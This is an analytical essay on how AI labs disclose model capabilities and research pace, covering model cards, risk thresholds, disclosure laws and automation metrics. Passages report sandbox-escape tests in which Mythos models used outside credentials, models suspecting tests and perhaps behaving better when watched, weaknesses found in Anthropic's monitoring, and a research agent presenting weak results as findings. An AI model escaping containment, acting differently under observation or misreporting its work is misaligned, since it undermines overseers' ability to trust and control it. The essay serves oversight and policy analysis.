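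The announcement therefore came days after the test results, whereas Mythos Preview's came six weeks after its first internal use. These delays aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's staff may have been using Astra for some time before the tests. Still, 27 days before Astra's release, outsiders learned its name, the area in which it was unusually strong and roughly how strong it was. They didn't learn any methods, and "cannot rule out" could describe a model well past the threshold or one only close to it.

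OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day it released Astra. The overview says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover previously unknown vulnerabilities and develop new attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing it at each stage.

A warning of this kind can also be advertising, because a lab benefits when investors think its models are powerful. What OpenAI did next is better evidence of Astra's abilities, because a company with an ordinary model would have had little reason to do it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model and encryption of its checkpoints, the copies that a lab saves during training. OpenAI also gave up sales by initially limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

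When Anthropic says that a model has not reached a threshold, readers get an upper limit on its capability, whereas OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical gives them a lower limit. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a successor twice as good at hacking would receive the same rating.

Readers can't use the two companies' verdicts to rank their models either. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below its higher cyber tier because it judged that the model could not conduct cyber operations completely on its own with novel attacks. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 problems (about 39%) on ExploitGym, a hacking test, while Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. The companies may have run the test differently, and one benchmark is not a full assessment. Still, the scores differ by only about three points, much less than the two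 verdicts would lead readers to expect.

OpenAI also revises its card after publication, so readers who compare cards need to know which version they have. According to the changelog, OpenAI (2026) updated some of Astra's alignment evaluations on 22 September and put the new results in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix on always-on agents built with the model.

### Why cards leave so much room

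Labs usually write a card for a model they are about to release, so the card tends to describe the version they chose to sell. METR's contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card covered an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The blogger thezvi suspects that Anthropic may have weakened the final model to keep it under the threshold. That is possible, but making a model safer or cheaper to run can also reduce its research ability by accident.

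Anthropic had already finished training a later model when it released Mythos 5.2, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scheduled risk reports partly address this lag between internal progress and public releases, because a lab has to write them whether or not it has a model to release. Outsiders learned about Anthropic's Model 2 from one of these reports.

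When a lab reports only which side of a threshold a model is on, readers get a range. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its 1 September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and kept it at "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Readers can tell that the estimated risk went up, but not by how much or whether it rose again between the two cards.

Publishing numbers doesn't solve this if the lab never says which number would cross the threshold. In one biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the work people submitted would have taken them 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic still placed the new model below its threshold for novel weapons, and thezvi reasonably asked what result would have put it above.

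Tests also become less informative as models master them. Suppose each new model has twice the odds of solving a typical problem on a 100-problem test. The successor to a model that solves 50 problems will solve about 67, but the successor to a model that solves 99 will solve 99.5 on average, a gain that hardly anyone will notice. A perfect score shows only that a model is at least good enough to solve every problem on the test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another hacking test, and Mythos 5.2 nearly did, so that benchmark can no longer show which of them is better or how much better their successors are.

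The lab also chooses the tests, decides how to run them and defines what counts as dangerous. Each choice can change the result.

In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic described a stricter threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help dangerous people, but now a model must be able to stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the card, as thezvi complains in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic applied the new wording in September, when it kept Opus 5.5 below the threshold partly because the model's failures limited its ability to substitute for such experts.

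Even small details of a test can affect how to interpret a score. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the token limit it had reported for one test from a million to unlimited. The same score is less impressive when the model has unlimited time to think.

Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and most of the tasks required an escape. The model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model also voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes real-world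 behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

### A late card and a missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and a full technical report in June. Google had called the March version experimental, though anyone could use it.

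Despite the delay, people outside Google could test the model's general ability from the first day, but they had to wait for the results of Google's own safety tests. In the June report, Google disclosed that the model had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that a revised version might reach the actual danger threshold within months. By then, outsiders had been using the model for nearly three months without knowing how close Google thought it was to that threshold.

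Google had usually published such documents with its major models, so the missing card was more noticeable than another missing paper on training methods would have been. But it was poor evidence of a bad result, because Google was racing OpenAI at the time and could have been late because it was in a hurry.

Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, although it had written a long, detailed one for Llama 3. A missing report is more likely to be informative when the company has recently been open, as Meta had. Llama 4 disappointed many of its users, and companies are less eager to explain a disappointing model. But people could download Llama 4 and judge its quality by trying it, so they learned little more from the lack of a report. They did lose an account of how Meta had trained the model and what had gone wrong.

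In both cases, outsiders knew a document was missing because they could see the model. If a lab uses a model only internally, outsiders may not know there is anything to document. New laws might fill this gap.

### What the law makes public

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under all three, some information is public and some goes only to officials.

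| Rule | Published | Sent only to officials |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each newly released frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally quarterly, and incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports on released models, broadly as in California | Quarterly summaries on internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours |
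| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The full framework, the full model reports and reports of serious incidents |

The right-hand column contains the most relevant information about internal progress. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a lab doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. The lab must explain in its published framework how it manages the risks of internal use, but it sends its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. Readers of the framework therefore can't tell whether a lab has a powerful model it hasn't disclosed.

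SB 53 improves the documents that labs publish by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Grossman's argument that sellers end up disclosing everything depended on a rule against lying, and California now has a limited version of that rule. Labs can still remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

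The EU code requires more detail about how developers use their own models. Charnock and colleagues note that a model report must describe this use, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". That could help an official judge how much research a lab has automated. However, the developer must provide this report only when it puts a model on the market. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the main document for a model used only internally is the framework, which is much more general.

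Even the officials may not learn enough. The paper identifies three kinds of gap, which affect all of these rules.

- The scope is unclear. The California and New York laws both refer to models that a company uses "extensively" inside, but neither defines the word. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, and a lab's AI researcher might come close to that description.
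- The reports are periodic, while internal systems change all the time. Neither state says which changes between quarterly summaries a lab must report. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, from one summary to the next. In the EU, the developer itself decides whether a change is important enough for a new assessment.
- Officials depend on the company for the facts. They receive summaries but not the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. New York will at least have a register of developers, though not of their internal systems. California has no register, but it protects some employees who report dangers.

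The paper's analysis dates from January 2026, and New York finalised its act that spring, so some details may have changed.

The paper compares these rules with those for nuclear power and medicine. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit plans for their trials before the trials start. AI labs mostly report once a product is ready. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code, data and model weights, but they would need to know which company to ask. The government could also enforce the law only for models that companies release.

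### A proposal for models that stay inside

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what a lab should disclose about the models it uses for its own research. Under capability, the lab would say how its internal models relate to its public ones, where the internal models are much stronger, and how they score on a few benchmarks of AI research and programming. It would update the scores after every major internal upgrade or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

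Outsiders would learn more about pace from other items. A lab would report how much of the computing it uses internally to run models goes to its internal models, and whether those models work for minutes, hours or days without human direction. It would also report what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. If models started working for days instead of hours, and people reviewed fewer of their changes, outsiders would have a better sign of automation than a rising number of papers. The remaining items concern safeguards, forbidden uses and who has access. Outsiders would learn almost nothing about new training methods, because the proposal deliberately keeps technical details private.

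Labs could object to greater openness on several grounds, most of which Charnock and colleagues anticipate. Rivals could infer a new training run from a sudden change in computing use, long before the product appears. Competitors who learned that a lab was shifting its chips to internal research might feel they had to do the same, which could speed up the race. Details of safeguards could help hackers, or even a misaligned model, get around them. And a lab that admits its models work with little supervision invites criticism.

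Charnock and colleagues answer that labs can publish the sensitive facts after a delay, or as rounded or relative figures, and share the rest privately with regulators and auditors. They also note that companies already disclose some of this. OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later versions. Private access can also improve safety directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

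The outside access that Charnock and colleagues recommend works better for regulators than for the public. METR had close to that level of access when it investigated Anthropic's research pace from mid-August to late October 2026. Anthropic gave it information on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment from the labs, although they give it free access to their models. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

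Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. The second reason is stronger than ordinary trade secrecy, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger METR was investigating. But outsiders can't judge how strong it is without seeing what Anthropic removed.

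METR could at least tell readers that redactions had affected important evidence and describe the missing items in general terms. It also acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore got an independent estimate of one lab's pace, but it had a wide margin of error and they could not repeat the calculation.

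## What labs say about unreleased models and their own research pace

Labs also publish information about their internal work that neither the law nor their own policies require. Some of it consists of demonstrations that an unreleased model can do something difficult. The rest consists of self-measurements, which are figures a lab reports on how its own research is changing. Outsiders use demonstrations to judge capability and self-measurements to judge pace, but learn little about methods from either. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

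### Mathematics from models nobody else could use

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, a blog post that quotes the announcement, notes that the model was not the forthcoming GPT-5 and could spend hours on a problem. OpenAI published the proofs but chose the graders itself. Google DeepMind announced the same score for one of its own models a few days later, so OpenAI's lead, if it had one, was small.

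This result is easier to date than most because the questions were new that week, so OpenAI can't have held it back for months. The company was more guarded about how it had trained the model. Scientific American interviewed two members of the team, Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu, and the magazine's questions indicate that they had begun preparing for the contest only a few months earlier.

In 2026 OpenAI moved on to research mathematics. *Our First Proof submissions*, published that February, describes how the company ran an internal model on all ten problems in a challenge set by leading experts, who already had the solutions. OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct. It had also believed its answer to the second problem was correct, but withdrew that claim after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

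On 1 August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. This was six days before OpenAI warned about the model's hacking ability and 33 days before it released the model. The results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of an argument. Lean users can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that the word did not appear in OpenAI's files.

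The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by another unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim the previous month about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (2026), the company warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

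A mathematician can verify a Lean proof by running the checker, but still has to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it matches the problem people cared about. The checker also can't determine whether a result is new or interesting. Manuscripts without Lean proofs take much more work to review. If only a third of the 722 manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, and an expert needed two weeks for each, reviewing them would take one person more than nine years.

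### A minimum, but no rate

A demonstration, such as a model proving a theorem, is a lower bound on what the model can do with the computing power, attempts and human help that the lab gave it. The lab may have a stronger model that it didn't show, or the same model may be able to solve harder problems that nobody gave it.

The bound is looser when outsiders don't know how often the model failed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported OpenAI's claim that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems in August, but added that there was no news of how many problems had cost $2,000 without being solved. A model that solves every problem it tries needs ten attempts to produce ten results, while one that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 1,000. At $2,000 each, those 1,000 attempts would cost $2 million, which OpenAI could afford. Both models can prove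 hard theorems, but a researcher could rely only on the first. In February, outsiders knew the number of problems because other people had set them, and about half of the answers seemed to hold up.

The same problem affects AI-generated research papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

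The 13 months between the olympiad and the ten results of August 2026 can't be used to measure a pace of progress. An olympiad problem and an open problem in coding theory have no common scale, and OpenAI may have used far more computing power for one than for the other. The length of the gap is also uncertain, because the olympiad result could only have come from July, but an open problem could have been solved months before it was announced.

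Demonstrations by OpenAI's competitors don't help much in comparing the companies' models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced advances in mathematics, but each company chooses its own problems. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. That is 50 times OpenAI's limit for a single theorem, but the difference in spending doesn't show which company's model was more capable.

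### Three measures of automation

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own work AI systems were doing. Their main claims used three different definitions.

| Measure | What the company counts | Reported result | How the result could improve without faster research |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D Automation Index (Anthropic) | AI research work in which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Staff delegate tasks that take as long as before |
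| Code share (Anthropic) | Code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | People spend the time they save on reviewing Claude's code |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Whether a system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Goal reached by September 2026 | Agents complete tasks that were not holding research up |

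The R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "collaborates" at AL3, meaning it can do large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated its work, using internal records such as Slack messages. In August, more than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, with at least 64% at AL3. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

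The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much Claude improved. For example, if Claude could complete 45% of each of many research tasks from a single prompt in February and 55% of each by August, it would have gone from doing less than half of each task to doing most of it. All of those tasks could then move from "collaborates" to "leads" after a modest improvement.

Anthropic published the code share in June in *When AI builds itself*. The company argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that it therefore had to provide internal evidence. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if short scripts were included.

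The same essay says that engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the average engineer would be writing the other 20% by hand, which is about 1.6 times an engineer's total daily output in 2024. It seems more likely that Claude's share was closer to 90%, or that the two figures count slightly different code.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern "according to our measurements". It also reported that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

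Those agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of a research intern includes tasks several times longer than that, but it doesn't require an agent to work alone, so OpenAI can meet it even if a person has to correct the agent along the way.

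### Why none of them measures speed

Anthropic has already found that writing code faster doesn't speed up everything else. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint once Claude was producing so much of it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

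Here f is the share of the original working time taken up by the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If AI took over 26% of the original work and did it ten times as fast, the whole process would be about 1.3 times as fast. If that 26% took no time at all, the process would be only 1.35 times as fast.

Claude's effect at Anthropic could be larger than the 26% figure suggests, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. The index covers the work people do now, which may differ from what they did before they had agents. To calculate a speedup from the 26%, outsiders would need to know how long the work used to take, how long it takes now, and whether it was delaying other work.

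OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays has a similar problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent does a tenth of a researcher's daily work, 3.1 agent-workdays add 31% to each person's work. If it does as much as a whole researcher, they add 310%. In either case, a shortage of chips could still hold up the added work.

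OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures, and that people still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents produced. Each researcher was running more experiments on average than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially over that period.

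The post helps readers judge announcements that a lab is slowing down. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power its teams gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week after it tightened security around Astra on 7 August. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. Outsiders who heard only about the restrictions might have inferred that this research had slowed sharply, when OpenAI had mostly moved its chips to other models.

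### How the claims compare with other evidence

In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (2026), technologist and author Ramez Naam was sceptical of a dramatic acceleration. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI's September post reports that agents' success rates on tasks from its researchers generally rose between January and July.

Both could be right if they concern different tasks. Researchers who learn which tasks an agent handles well will give it more of those, and its success rate can then rise without any improvement in the agent. They may also give it harder tasks, which would hide an improvement. OpenAI tried to allow for this by grouping tasks by how long a human would need. But an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

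A more general test comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They asked whether AI's help with research was strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if a lab adds no people or chips. This is a different question from whether progress has doubled, which Anthropic's system cards address. In simplified form, their condition is

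return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort to improve it have both grown about threefold a year. For the last term they used 6.5, meaning a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. The middle term must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. At that level, one point of capability leads to 15% more research effort, then to 15% higher efficiency, and then to roughly one more point.

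The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. An average of 15% would require more than a ninefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make their conclusion safer for the period as a whole. But the recent effect could still be larger than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, well above the threshold. The researchers expect the effect to have grown and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

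The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, which the labs presumably know much better than outsiders. One estimate cited in the paper is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate.

For this reason the paper lists data for labs to publish, including growth in algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending between people and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. No public data exist on how much labs spend running AI systems for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the share itself. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would mean something very different from growth from 0.5%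 to 50%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors said the labs had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months but could release much more.

In a test closer to actual research, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for AI use, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. It couldn't look up the papers' findings because they weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

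The agent did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It tested ideas on small datasets that it had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both runs it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its AI budget unspent. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts dozens of times, but they never recommended acceptance, and the agent usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's coding tool, produced similar failures.

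Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Both companies have released stronger models since then and may have better ones internally. The results don't contradict Anthropic's 26% or OpenAI's research intern, because both definitions assume that a person supplies the direction. But the results suggest that agents were still weak at supplying that direction themselves, at least in mid-2026.

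*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches but still be unable to reach the rest. If AI research is like this, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads could rise rapidly for a few months and then stall as the easy tasks run out. That could happen before the share passes half, which it would do by the following spring if the trend from February to August continued.

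### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

A lab that appears to be speeding up attracts investors and recruits, and also customers if it sells the product credited with the speedup. When Anthropic says that Claude writes most of its code, it is also advertising Claude. OpenAI had a more specific reason to claim success in September 2026, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI had set the goal and deadline itself, and had also chosen the measurements.

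Labs also have reasons to understate their progress. Signs of rapid automation may lead regulators to intervene, prompt rivals to put more of their chips into research, or bring a lab closer to a threshold in its safety policy. Kirgis and colleagues noticed OpenAI's July announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. OpenAI may have thought it belonged in an announcement instead, but readers who relied on the system card missed it.

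Political motives make the direction of any bias harder to guess. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI released its figures at the same time as a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic released its index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal. A company that wants regulation can strengthen its case by showing how quickly AI is taking over research, and the same figures can impress investors.

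The unflattering details are the most believable, as they were in the Opus 5.5 card. OpenAI gained little by admitting how often people had to step in to help its agents. Anthropic, a company known for safety, disclosed that only about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. The headline figures may well be accurate too, but each lab could choose from many measures and probably preferred those that had changed the most.

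Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reported that Anthropic had urged other developers to publish similar measurements. Common definitions would make it harder for each lab to choose one that favours it, although the labs would still be measuring their own work.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in people from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees' to its processes, systems and data.

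METR had roughly this kind of access for its November assessment of Anthropic's research pace, but it began that work about a month before Amodei's essay, so the assessment can't have resulted from the pledge.

Access helps the public only if evaluators can report what they find, and in November Anthropic's redactions limited what they could report. Embedded evaluators could copy METR's approach to its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the review process and the differences between the two versions. Readers could therefore see how METR's opinion had changed after discussions with the company.

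Evaluators could check some claims without revealing secrets. For example, they could draw 200 random items from Anthropic's work records and rate them by hand on the same scale. If they found that Claude had led 52 of them, the true share would probably be between 20% and 32%, and the public would no longer have to rely on Claude's ratings of its own work. At OpenAI, they could publish the number of mathematical problems a model attempted alongside the number it solved.
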